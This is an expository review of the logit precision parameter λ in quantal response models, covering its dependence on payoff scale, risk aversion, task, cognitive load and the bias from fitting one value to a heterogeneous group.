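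The estimate of λ for game A was 5.38 per ten cents. With that value, the model predicts that Row will choose up 69% of the time in game A and 55% in game C, with nearly all of the drop between A and B. When Column has more at stake, Column reacts strongly to any imbalance in Row's choices, so the two players' choices are consistent with each other only if Row stays close to 50%. In the experiment, Row's rate fell by one percentage point between A and B and by five between A and C.

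The estimate of λ fell from 5.38 in game A to 1.97 in game C because behaviour hardly changed while the payoffs quadrupled. If the students had behaved exactly the same in both games, the estimate for game C would have been a quarter of 5.38, or 1.35. The actual estimate is closer to that than to the 5.38 expected if λ were constant. The students in game C played slightly closer to the Nash equilibrium than those in game A, but an analyst who saw only the two estimates might think they were much less rational.

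McKelvey and colleagues then tested whether differences between people could explain the missing effect of the stakes. They let λ vary between players, and this version of the theory fitted the data significantly better. The students probably did differ, but this doesn't fully explain the missing effect. Quadrupling the payoffs is equivalent to quadrupling everyone's λ, so each person should still become more precise. The overall change would be small only if many of them were already so precise, or so unresponsive, that four times the money made little difference.

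### Risk aversion can look like noise

In game A, Column went left 23% of the time, so Row earned about 20 cents on average by going up and about 8 cents by going down. Row went up only 64% of the time, which suggests a low λ. But going up gave Row only about a one in four chance of winning 90 cents, and a cautious player might not find that much better than the more likely 10 cents from going down.

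*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) adds risk aversion to the model by replacing each money payoff x with a utility of x to the power 1 − r. When r is zero, the player cares only about the average payoff. When r is 0.5, utility is the square root of money, so four times the money gives only twice the utility.

They estimated r and the noise parameter μ together in three sets of data:

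| Data | Risk aversion r | Noise parameter μ | λ = 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| McKelvey and colleagues' four games | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |
| Goeree and colleagues' own game | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |

The estimates of risk aversion are almost identical, while the largest value of λ is 15 times the smallest. Goeree and colleagues suspect that the differences in noise come from payoff scales, subject pools and procedures. They tried to put the payoffs on comparable scales, but found it hard to compare lottery tickets with cash. The table is therefore poor evidence that Ochs's subjects were more precise than the others. It does show that risk aversion, which has no units, is much easier to compare across these experiments than λ.

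Risk aversion may also explain part of what happened when McKelvey and colleagues raised the stakes. With r = 0.43, Row is indifferent between going up and going down in games A, B and C when Column goes left 22% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who cares only about average payoffs. Column actually went left 23% to 26% of the time, so Row was nearly indifferent in all three games. Between B and C, only Row's prizes grow. Multiplying the values of two about equally attractive options makes little difference to the choice between them, so Goeree and colleagues' model predicts essentially no change. The model does less well between A and B, where it still predicts that Row will go up less often by several percentage points, but the rate fell by only one.

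A game designed by Goeree and colleagues shows that estimates of λ can be badly misleading if the analyst gets the payoffs wrong. Each player chooses between a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.70 or 10 cents. They proved that if players care only about average money, Column must choose the risky option at least half the time in any QRE, whatever the value of λ. In six sessions with 10 to 12 people each, Column chose it 35% of the time overall and less than half the time in every session. An analyst who used money as the payoff would get a best-fitting λ of zero, which implies that the players chose at random, even though Column chose the safe option about two-thirds of the time.

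The same people also made ten choices between safe and risky lotteries built from the same four payoffs, with no opponent. Those choices gave an r of 0.31, somewhat below the 0.44 from the game but clearly above zero. This is the best evidence that risk aversion is more than an extra parameter that happens to improve the fit. Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which people misperceive probabilities. It fitted Ochs's data about as well, but only if people underweight small probabilities, whereas other studies have found that they overweight them.

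### Comparing groups

Researchers who study transport and shopping don't know the utility of each option, so they estimate a coefficient for each of its features. Each coefficient is λ multiplied by a taste, so a difference between groups could come from either one. Suppose that in one city, an extra minute of travel lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.10 and an extra dollar lowers them by 0.50. In another city, the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. People in the second city could care half as much about both time and money, or they could have the same tastes as people in the first city and half the λ.

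The ratio of the coefficients avoids the problem, because λ cancels. In both cities, saving a minute is worth 20 cents. This is why economists often report how much people would pay for an improvement instead of reporting the coefficients.

Swait and Louviere proposed a test for such comparisons in 1993. The analyst first checks whether all of one group's coefficients are the same multiple of the other group's, allowing for sampling error. If they are not, the groups have different tastes, and a difference in λ alone cannot explain the results. If they are, the analyst can assume the groups have the same tastes and estimate the ratio of their λ values. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a model that does this by letting the variance of the random shocks differ between groups, or between harder and easier choices.

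A group can have a lower λ because unmeasured factors vary more among its members, even if they are no more careless than another group. The sociologist Paul Allison made this point in 1999, using data on the promotion of male and female biochemists. Publishing more articles seemed to help men more than women. But if unmeasured factors varied more among the women, all their coefficients would shrink, even if each article helped both groups equally.

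Some analysts also let λ vary from person to person. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), Fiebig and colleagues let both λ and tastes vary, and compared the resulting model with simpler ones on ten data sets. But if one person's coefficients are all half as large as another's, that person may choose more randomly or may care half as much about every measured feature, and both explanations predict the same choices. Davis and colleagues cite Hess and Rose's warning that even a model with both kinds of variation may be unable to distinguish them.

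### Putting values on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to rescale the payoffs of every experiment so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. λ then no longer depends on the currency. In McKelvey and colleagues' game A, the best payoff is 90 cents, so a λ of 5.38 per ten cents becomes 5.38 × 9, or about 48. In game C, the best payoff is $3.60, so a λ of 1.97 per ten cents becomes 1.97 × 36, or about 71. The two values now differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.7, and game C has the larger value instead of game A.

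Rescaling in this way assumes that people judge a payoff gap relative to the range of payoffs in front of them, so multiplying all payoffs by four would not change their choices. McKelvey and colleagues' results are closer to this assumption than to a constant λ per dollar. But the range can depend on options that nobody picks. If the experimenter adds such an option with a loss of $100, the range and the rescaled λ both become much larger, although people behave just as before. In a game, the analyst also has to decide whether to use one range for all players or a separate one for each. With separate ranges, 10 cents would count as much for Column in game A as 90 cents does for Row.

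Risk aversion makes the choice of scale more important. Bland and Turocy point out that λ is hard to interpret when risk aversion changes, because the units of utility change with it. For example, suppose someone can have $4 for certain or toss a coin for $10 or $1. A common formula for the utility of x dollars is x to the power 1 − r, divided by 1 − r (or ln x when r is 1). A more risk-averse person should take the $4 more often. With an ordinary logit rule and a fixed λ, this is true only up to a point:

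| Risk aversion r | Takes the $4: ordinary logit, λ = 1 | Takes the $4: gap divided by range, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 42% |
| 1 | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 57% | 95% |
| 5 | 53% | 99% |

As r rises from 2 to 5, the utilities of all three sums of money move closer together. The gap between the two options shrinks, so under the ordinary logit rule the more cautious person chooses more randomly.

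The last column uses contextual utility, which Nathaniel Wilcox proposed in 2011. It divides the gap in utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes on offer, here $10 and $1. The units of utility cancel, and a more risk-averse person is always more likely to take the safe option. In this example, an analyst using the ordinary rule could mistake extreme caution for noise, while contextual utility distinguishes the two. But it also assumes that people judge gaps relative to the range, so it has the same weakness when the range includes outcomes that nobody cares about.

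Authors can also report how often a person picks the better option at a stated payoff gap. This makes a fitted value easier to understand and requires them to state the units. But which game's players look more precise still depends on how the gap is stated. For a gap of one cent, the estimates imply that people choose the better option 63% of the time in game A and 55% in game C. For a gap of 1% of the largest payoff in the game, the estimates imply 62% in game A and 67% in game C.

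The conversion can change λ by a large factor. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) model a market in which companies that run language models compete for paying users. Each user picks a company by the logit rule, based on the quality of its answers minus the price, both in dollars. To choose a realistic λ (which they write as β), they cite experiments that found values from 4 to 16 with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A user in their model typically gains about $0.005, so they divide 4 and 16 by 0.005 to get a range of 800 to 3,200 per dollar. They use 1,000 for their main results.

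Rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1 means dividing them by their range, but $0.005 is a typical payoff, not a range. If the companies offered gains from $0.003 to $0.007, the range would be $0.004 and the converted values would be 1,000 to 4,000. If every company's gain then rose by $0.005, the typical gain would double, so Artola Velasco and colleagues' method would halve the converted values even though the gaps between companies had not changed. This probably matters little for their conclusions, since they find qualitatively similar results at other values of λ.

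The larger uncertainty is whether people respond to fractions of a cent as sharply as they do to laboratory stakes. Suppose the payoffs in the original experiments had a range of one dollar. The values of 4 to 16 would then also be values per dollar, and an analyst who believed that λ per dollar is constant would use them unconverted. If one company is better than another by a tenth of a cent, the converted values imply that between 69% and 96% of users choose it, while the unconverted values imply that just over 50% do.

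## Does the same person keep the same value from task to task?

If λ were a trait like height, a person would have the same value in every task, once the payoffs were on a common scale. A weaker possibility is that people's values change between tasks but their ranking stays the same. Suppose Anna has a λ of 4 in one task and 2 in another, while Ben has 2 and 1. Anna is the more responsive of the two both times, so her λ in one task would still help to predict how she compares with Ben in the other. The evidence is mostly against people keeping the same value, and gives limited support to their keeping the same ranking.

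### One value for 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options for each player, counting each of 1,208 distinct games once from each player's side. They recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished. Each person played 20 different games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and people were paid one cent per point for one randomly chosen game.

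The compared models combine the logit rule with a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-1 player responds to an opponent who chooses at random, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player. Players can also be risk-averse. In the simplest versions, λ and the other parameters are the same in every game.

To score a model, Zhu and colleagues place it between two benchmarks. The lower one predicts a 50–50 split in every game. The upper one is a neural network that takes the eight payoffs of a game and learns to predict how many people choose each option. A model's completeness is the share of the distance between the two that it covers. In the preprint of the same study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) give an average squared error of 0.0875 for the 50–50 guess, 0.0073 for the network and 0.0218 for the level-1 model with a fixed λ. That model removes 0.0657 of a possible 0.0802,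 so its completeness is 82%. (The final score averages this with the same calculation for the share of variance explained, which here also gives 82%.)

The network is a hard benchmark to beat. Only about 39 people chose in each game, so even predictions that matched the true choice probabilities would have an average squared error of about 0.004.

| Model | What may differ between games | Completeness |
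|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 | nothing | 82% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's λ | nothing | 86% |
| Level 1 | the player's λ | 91% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's λ | the player's λ and the belief | 96% |
| Mixture of levels | λ, the belief and the steps of reasoning | 97% |

(The preprint gives Nash equilibrium 24%, based only on the variance explained. Its squared error is nearly twice that of the 50–50 guess.)

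To let λ differ between games, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to compute λ from the payoffs, and then used that value in the logit formula. This more flexible model also did better on 500 new games with new players, where fitting accidents of the original data would not have helped. On the new games, the level-2 model explained 81% of the variance with fixed parameters and 89% when the noise could vary. Once λ and the belief could vary, letting the number of reasoning steps vary as well added only one percentage point.

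So a single λ captures most of what can be predicted about these games, and letting it vary captures most of the rest. But the study compares games rather than people, since its models treat everyone who played a game as one average player. According to *Homogeneity Bias*, a single λ fitted to a mixed group should not be expected to agree across games, so some of the variation could come from pooling different people. Fitting a λ to each person would be difficult, because even if every payoff gap had the most informative size, 20 choices would give a standard error of about a third of λ.

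### What makes a game complex

Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to complexity, meaning how hard it is to work out what the other player will do and how to respond. They started with 18 features of the payoffs and used a regression to discard those that added little. The seven that remained form the complexity index. The weights below show how much λ changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The average λ was 9.3 in the study's units.

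| Feature of the game | Change in λ |
|---|---|
| Player's best payoff minus the opponent's best payoff | −0.85 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | +0.80 |
| Variance of the player's own payoffs | −0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning before the best response settles | −0.38 |
| Player's best payoff | −0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity of the player's options | −0.28 |
| Difference between the players' payoffs when their roles are swapped | +0.09 |

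Excess dissimilarity measures how much the options trade off against each other. Suppose option A pays 21 or 19, depending on the opponent, and option B pays 20 or 18. A is better by one point either way, which is easy to see. If A instead pays 30 or 10, it is still better by one point on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but the player has to weigh a gain of 10 against a loss of 8. Excess dissimilarity is the average size of the two payoff differences minus the difference between the options' average payoffs, which is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first game and 9 − 1 = 8 in the second. A level-1 player with a fixed λ and no risk aversion would choose A equally often in both games.

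Zhu and colleagues' index may partly reflect the scale of the payoffs rather than the difficulty of the game, because payoff ranges varied widely across their games. Three parts of the index tend to grow when the player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant: the player's best payoff, the variance of the payoffs and the player's advantage over the opponent. When McKelvey and colleagues quadrupled the stakes in matching pennies, the estimate of λ fell by more than half although the game was no harder.

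Response times and reported uncertainty are the best evidence that the index also captures difficulty. In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.23 in the follow-up, which used 500 new games and 1,008 new people. After each choice in the follow-up, people also rated on a slider how certain they were that it was their best decision, and their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 with the index. Larger payoffs might make people think for longer, but there is no obvious reason why they should make people less sure. Still, these correlations mean that the index accounts for only about 5% of the variation between games in response time and uncertainty. Its seven features also explain only a third of the variation in λ, so much of what makes people noisier in one game than another remains unidentified.

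### Practice

A person's λ might also change within a single game as they learn how it works. The estimates from Ochs's matching pennies experiment rose from 1.57 in periods 17–32 to 3.31 in periods 33–48. This looks like learning, but the increase comes almost entirely from Column, who went left 30% of the time, down from 39%. When Turocy (2016) recomputed the estimates in *Doing statistical game theory*, the fitted equilibria had Row going up 61% of the time at both values of λ. Row's observed play moved further from the Nash equilibrium, from going up 57% of the time to 61%.

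Turocy also simulated 100 experiments in which two players with a λ of 1.5 played this game 50 times. The estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 5.2, and only half fell between 1.05 and 1.88. If we followed just one pair of players for 50 rounds, their λ could therefore easily appear to double by chance. A doubling by chance is much less likely in Ochs's data, where the longer blocks each contain well over a thousand plays.

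McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ by period in four sets of experiments. According to Gressani's summary in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games* (2015), λ tends to rise with repetition, but not always, and in some experiments it stays fairly low even in late periods.

This fits Compte's idea that λ stops rising once the players' responses to each other no longer settle. In Ochs's game, if λ is 1.57 and Row plays Up one percentage point more often than in equilibrium, Column responds by playing Left 0.84 points less often, and Row then plays Up 0.44 points less often than in equilibrium. The deviation shrinks with each round of responses and dies out. At a λ of 3.31, Column's response is 1.55 points and Row's is 1.69, so the deviation grows.

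The two cases meet at a λ of about 2.5, where Compte's method would stop. At that value, the model predicts that Row goes up 62% of the time and Column goes left 34% of the time. The actual averages over the first 48 periods were 57% and 35%. That is fairly close for a prediction with no free parameter, but the estimate for the third block, 3.31, is above the limit. Compte notes that the limit is higher if players adjust gradually instead of responding fully each time, so this estimate doesn't refute the theory. But the theory becomes harder to test, because we would need to know how fast people adjust.

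Since the limit depends on the game, Compte sees no reason to expect the same λ in different games, even from the same people. The theory also fits McKelvey and colleagues' finding about stakes, because multiplying all payoffs by four divides the limit on λ by four and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

### Mental load and time pressure

Someone who is trying to remember a phone number while choosing between two insurance policies may choose differently from usual. The distraction may make them more cautious or less patient, or it may lower λ and leave their preferences unchanged.

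A change in λ is easy to mistake for a change in risk preference. Suppose someone takes the safe option 80% of the time in one set of choices and 20% of the time in another, where the risky option is much better. If cognitive load halves λ, it also halves the log-odds, so the person now takes the safe option 67% of the time in the first set and 33% in the second. An experimenter who used only the first set would conclude that load makes people take more risks, while one who used only the second would conclude that it makes them more cautious. Experiments on load and risk have found both results, and some have found no effect.

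Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, tested the two explanations against each other with a model that includes both. They varied load with a running memory task, in which people must notice when an item matches one from a few steps earlier. Each person made choices under different amounts of load, so differences between people can't explain the results. In three experiments, on risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and strategic games, load reduced the consistency of choices more than it changed preferences. This held for individuals as well as for the group.

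This is good evidence that λ can change within a person during an experiment. But the effect may depend on the kind of load and on how consistency is measured. In a 2017 laboratory experiment, people memorised a number while dividing a budget between options. The memory task made them worse at reasoning problems but did not affect the consistency of their budget choices.

Time pressure should also lower λ if people use the time to work out which option is better. To test this, an experimenter has to impose the time limit, because difficulty can make choices both slower and less accurate. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it made people take longer over complex games and choose less precisely. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021), in *On the consistency of cognitive load*, used a design that would suit this test, in which the same people worked under time pressure, under three different memory tasks,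 and without any load.

### Choosing how precise to be

People may also set λ for each choice, by comparing the benefit of a higher value with the effort it takes. In the models described earlier, where precision also takes effort, λ stays the same whatever the stakes.

Suppose each unit of λ takes effort equivalent to 0.1 payoff units. With two options and a payoff gap g, expected earnings increase with λ at the rate g²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. The person should keep raising λ until this rate falls to 0.1.

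| Payoff gap | Chosen λ | Takes the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 99.4% |

When little is at stake, the person makes no effort and chooses at random. At a gap of 1, some care is worthwhile. At a gap of 4, a lower λ is enough, because even a fairly careless person will notice which option is better. The cost of effort is the same in every row, so the stable trait in this person is that cost, not λ. The example also shows how λ can fall when the stakes rise, as it did in McKelvey and colleagues' experiment. But in the example, people would make far fewer mistakes at the higher stakes, while the behaviour of the experiment's subjects hardly changed.

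Gressani applies the same idea to repeated games. Each player chooses how much effort to put into raising λ, with diminishing returns. Players also estimate their opponents' λ and tend to adjust their own towards it, so playing against a precise opponent makes a player more precise. In a two-player simulation of 100 periods, both values of λ rose quickly, then fluctuated between about 1.5 and 2.5. This resembles the experiments, where λ often rises and then levels off or fluctuates.

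A weakness of Gressani's model is that the reward for precision is separate from the game's payoffs. In the simulation, it is the square root of λ. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether players will take more care when more money is at stake, which is the main thing we want from a theory of chosen precision. The levelling off also follows from the assumption of diminishing returns, so it isn't strong evidence that people weigh benefits against drawbacks in this way.

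### Does the ranking of people carry over?

Even if practice, load and stakes all change λ, people might still rank in the same order from task to task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, one of two boxes held gold coins, and the coins switched boxes without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, with up to five pictures to remember. Here λ multiplies the value a person has learned to expect from an option, and the model updates that value after each reward.

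Eckstein and colleagues found that the fitted values varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The average noise parameter μ was 0.095 with the butterflies and 0.33 with the boxes, roughly equivalent to a λ of 10.5 and a λ of 3. The higher noise with the boxes makes sense, because someone who never tries the other box won't find out that the coins have moved.

People's ranking by noise carried over in part from task to task. Among people of the same age, someone whose noise was one standard deviation above average with the butterflies was on average 0.28 standard deviations above average with the boxes and 0.19 above with the pictures. Noise with the boxes barely predicted noise with the pictures (0.04). Eckstein and colleagues tested how much of this weakness came from imprecise estimates by simulating people whose parameters were exactly the same in all three tasks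 and analysing them in the same way. The real correlations were clearly lower than the simulated ones for every pair of tasks except the butterflies and the pictures, where noise carried over about as well as the method could detect.

The consistency between tasks may have little to do with how people judge payoffs. In all three tasks, people with noisier choices also tended to miss more trials and respond more slowly and erratically. Someone who is bored or distracted for the whole session will look noisy in every task, even if they would choose precisely on another day.

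Testing people again on a different day avoids this problem. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five tasks, including gambles, slot machines and a choice between four doors whose chances of reward kept changing. Two weeks later, 115 of them did the tasks again. The average reliability was 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.64 when a single model covered both sessions and allowed for imprecise estimates. These averages cover λ and other parameters, such as learning rates and risk aversion.

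Estimates from different tasks agreed less well. The strongest correlation between two parameters that play the role of λ was 0.23, between the doors task and the slot machine task, and it rose to 0.35 after allowing for imprecise estimates. A person's learning rate in one task did not predict their learning rate in another. Pike and colleagues found that grouping parameters by task described the data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, although neither grouping fitted well.

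*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024) compared two learning tasks in 89 people and found a higher correlation between tasks, 0.47, for sensitivity to positive feedback, which acts like λ for rewards. Sensitivity to negative feedback showed no such correlation, so a model may need separate λs for a person's responses to positive and negative feedback.

Economists also measure rationality without λ, by checking whether someone's choices contradict each other, as when a person picks apples over pears at one set of prices and pears over apples at another, although apples were just as affordable. An efficiency index measures how much money the contradictions waste. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, asked 148 people to share money with their best friend at various exchange rates, and repeated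 the task in the same session. The reliability of the index was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they changed only how the options looked on the screen, for example from a slider to a diagram, agreement between the versions was about 0.4.

One way to get a feel for these numbers is to pick two people at random and see who scores higher. If the scores follow a bell curve and we treat the figures as correlations, this is how often the same person comes out ahead both times:

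| What we compare | Correlation | Same person ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No relation at all | 0 | 50% |
| λ in two different tasks, strongest pair of 2026 | 0.23 | 57% |
| The same pair, allowing for imprecise estimates | 0.35 | 61% |
| Same task two weeks later, all parameters | 0.43 | 64% |
| The same, allowing for imprecise estimates | 0.64 | 72% |
| Consistency index, same task in one session | 0.43–0.52 | 64–67% |

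Reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how precisely we measure them, so it can be low even when each person is stable. Suppose each estimate of λ has a standard error of 0.5. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 0.8. If the people are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability drops to 0.5, even though each person's λ is as stable as before. Nitsch and colleagues found that this was the main problem with the consistency index. Most people were about equally consistent, so small errors were enough to change how they ranked.

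This can't explain all of the results for λ. Eckstein and colleagues' simulated people differed from each other about as much as the real people did, but their rankings were still more consistent from task to task than the real people's.

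## What does one value mean when it is fitted to a mixed group?

Few experiments collect enough choices from each person to estimate an individual λ, so most researchers fit one value to everybody's choices together. If people differ, this pooled value is usually lower than the average of their individual values, by an amount that depends on the payoffs.

### Why the pooled value is below the average

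In a group where half the people have a λ of 0.5 and half have a λ of 4, the average λ is 2.25. When everyone chooses between two options whose payoffs differ by 1, the first half take the better option 62% of the time and the second half 98% of the time, for a group average of 80%. The single λ that gives 80% is 1.40. If everyone had a λ of 2.25, they would take the better option 90% of the time.

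The mixed group does worse because extra precision has diminishing returns. Reducing someone's λ from 2.25 to 0.5 lowers their accuracy by 28 percentage points, but raising it from 2.25 to 4 adds only 8, because they were already right 90% of the time.

Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that the same thing happens in every mixed group. Write S(x) for 1/[1 + exp(−x)], so that a person with a given λ takes the better of two options with probability S(λg), where g is the payoff gap. When x is positive, the curve S rises but gets flatter and flatter. For curves of this shape, Jensen's inequality holds: the average height of the curve at several points is no greater than its height at the average point. Applied to everyone's λg, this gives

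average of S(λg) ≤ S(average λ × g)

The left side is the rate at which the group takes the better option, and the pooled λ is the value that makes S(pooled λ × g) equal to that rate. Because S is increasing, the pooled λ can't be above the average λ. The two are equal only if everyone has the same λ.

The proof uses only the shape of the curve, so it also covers the probit model and any other model whose random shocks have a single-peaked distribution. It works in games too, as long as all players come from one group and meet at random, because they then all face the same payoff gap.

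The size of the difference depends on that gap. These are the results for the same two halves at four payoff gaps:

| Payoff gap | People with λ = 0.5 | People with λ = 4 | Whole group | Pooled λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 55.6% | 2.23 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 98.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 92.4% | over 99.9999% | 96.2% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 99.995% | over 99.9999% | 99.998% | 0.53 |

At tiny gaps the curve is almost straight, so the pooled value is close to the average. At large gaps, people with a λ of 4 make almost no mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes come from the other half, and the pooled value approaches their λ of 0.5. Golman proves that in any group of logit choosers, the pooled value moves from the average λ towards the lowest λ as the gap grows.

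The group therefore looks more than three times as precise at a gap of 0.1 as at a gap of 5, although nobody's λ has changed. If the experimenter used gaps of 0.1, 1 and 5 equally often and fitted one λ to all the choices, the estimate would be about 0.83. With that value, the model predicts that people take the better option 70% of the time at a gap of 1, but they actually take it 80% of the time. At a gap of 5, the model predicts too few mistakes.

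Golman concludes that studies which ignore differences between people underestimate their rationality. This is true if we measure a group's rationality by its average λ, but can be false if we use its average noise parameter μ. In the example, μ is 2 for one half of the group and 0.25 for the other, so the average is 1.125. The pooled μ is below that average at a gap of 1, where it is 0.71 (1/1.40), but above it at a gap of 5, where it is 1.55.

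When there are more than two options, a single λ usually can't reproduce a mixed group's choices exactly. Golman simulated about 8,000 cases of mixed groups playing symmetric games and found the best-fitting λ for each. The fitted λ was below the group's average λ in 93% of cases, and on average it was 85% of the group's average. The exceptions arise because changing λ also changes the equilibrium payoffs. When Golman held the payoffs fixed, the fitted λ was always below the group's average. The 85% figure depends on the simulated games and groups, so researchers can't use it to correct estimates from real experiments.

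### One estimate, many possible groups

In 1972, Guyer and Rapoport published an experiment with a game they called No Conflict, in which option A pays one unit more than option B whatever the other player does. The 214 subjects chose A 90% of the time. If everyone had the same λ, it would be ln 9, or about 2.2.

As Golman shows, many other groups would fit the data equally well. Half the subjects could have a λ of 1.5 and the other half 3.8, for an average of about 2.7. Or half could have a λ of about 1.39 (ln 4) and choose A 80% of the time, while the others almost never make a mistake. The average λ could then be as large as we like.

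These groups would behave very differently if the experimenter divided all the payoffs by 100. If everyone had a λ of 2.2, they would choose A only 50.5% of the time. If instead four-fifths of the subjects always chose the better option and the rest tossed a coin, the group would still choose A 90% of the time, and the pooled λ would rise from 2.2 to 220.

Golman proves a general version of this. For any pooled λ in one game and any other value, there is a mixed group and a second game that would produce both. So we can't use the pooled λ from one game to predict the pooled λ in another unless we know how people differ. We can still predict from the 90% figure alone, without estimating λ, that people will choose B at least 10% of the time when the payoffs are smaller, because nobody becomes more precise when less is at stake.

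An experimenter can look for a mixture by varying the payoff gap and checking whether the pooled λ falls as the gap grows. A falling λ suggests a mixture but doesn't prove one, because λ would also fall if each person judged gaps relative to the range of payoffs, or put less effort into easy choices. With enough choices from each person, we could tell these explanations apart, because in a mixture of logit choosers each individual's λ stays the same at all gaps.

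### A representative agent that is not logit

Another approach is to replace the mixed group with one imaginary person who chooses each option as often as the group does. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, calls this person a representative agent and proves that one exists under weak conditions. But the representative agent for a mixed group of logit choosers does not follow the logit rule.

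Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and half the group again has a λ of 0.5 and half a λ of 4. The group's shares are 74%, 16% and 9%, so people take the middle option 1.7 times as often as the worst one. If the best option is removed, the shares of the other two become 80% and 20%, and the ratio rises to about 4. Under the logit rule with a single λ, the ratio would have stayed the same.

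The ratio changes because nearly all the precise people take the best option when it is available, so most of those who choose one of the other two hardly respond to payoffs. When the best option disappears, the precise people move to the middle one.

We could try to save the random utility model by giving the representative agent shocks with some other distribution. With two options, this always works, even if the shocks must be independent and identically distributed. With four or more options, Golman proves that it can't be done if people's shocks differ in size. (With three, it usually can't.)

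A person with a low λ has large shocks to every option. For any one person, the difference between the shocks to options a and b is independent of the difference between the shocks to options c and d. But if we pick someone at random from a mixed group and the first difference is very large, this person probably has a low λ, so the second difference is likely to be large too. The representative agent's shocks must therefore depend on each other. So an analyst who fits the logit formula to pooled data is using the wrong formula, even if every person in the group follows it.

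Some weaker predictions still hold when choices are pooled. If everyone chooses better options more often than worse ones, so does the group. The group also becomes more likely to choose an option when its payoff rises, provided that everyone in it does.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested a prediction of the second kind on matching pennies games with different payoffs. With two options, the test checks that people choose an option at least as often in a game where its advantage over the other is larger. The shocks can have any distribution, as long as it is the same in every game. The pooled data clearly failed the test, but for more than half of the individual subjects, Melo and colleagues could not reject QRE.

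Melo and colleagues conclude that people differ substantially. However, differences in λ alone can't explain the result, because if people face the same payoffs and each person satisfies the prediction, their pooled choices should too. Some subjects may have violated the prediction themselves, or disliked risk, which the test assumes they don't. One person's data also contain far fewer choices than the pooled data, so violations are harder to detect in individuals.

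Some groups are so divided that one value describes nobody well. In a beauty contest game, each player names a number, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Beginners and experts may name very different numbers. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) applies a model of noisy, limited reasoning to such games. Raising the simulated players' precision concentrates their guesses around the rational answer, and lowering it spreads them out, but neither produces two separate clusters. The paper proposes fitting the model separately to beginners and experts.

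### Players who know that others differ

In a game, differences in λ also affect what players expect of each other. Rogers and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for mixed groups. In the first, heterogeneous QRE, each player has a private λ, and everyone knows the distribution of these values and how players with each value behave. Each player responds to the group's true average behaviour, with noise that depends on their own λ. If everyone has the same λ, this is the ordinary logit QRE.

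In a truncated QRE, players are unaware of anyone whose λ is above a limit that rises with their own λ. They know the true relative proportions of everyone else. For example, if the limit is the player's own λ, the most precise players have correct beliefs and everyone else underestimates how precise the group is.

The earlier battle of the sexes game shows the difference. If others give way with probability p, the payoff from giving way is 2 − 8p higher than the payoff from standing firm. Suppose half the players have a λ of 0.5 and the other half have a λ of 4.

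| How often they give way | Players with λ = 0.5 | Players with λ = 4 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous QRE | 45% | 16% | 30% |
| Truncated QRE, limit at own λ | 38% | 21% | 29% |

In a group where everyone has a λ of 4, players give way 28% of the time. In the mixed group with correct beliefs, players with a λ of 4 give way only 16% of the time, because the noisier players give way often enough to make standing firm more profitable. In the truncated version, the noisier players think everyone is like them and gives way 38% of the time, so they stand firm more often than they would with correct beliefs. But the overall rate of giving way is almost the same in both versions, so an experimenter who recorded only that rate could hardly tell them apart.

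Rogers and colleagues give three reasons why people might ignore more precise players. If someone could work out what a more precise player would do, they would usually want to do the same. People also tend to be overconfident about their own ability. Finally, considering more types of opponent takes effort, which may not be worthwhile.

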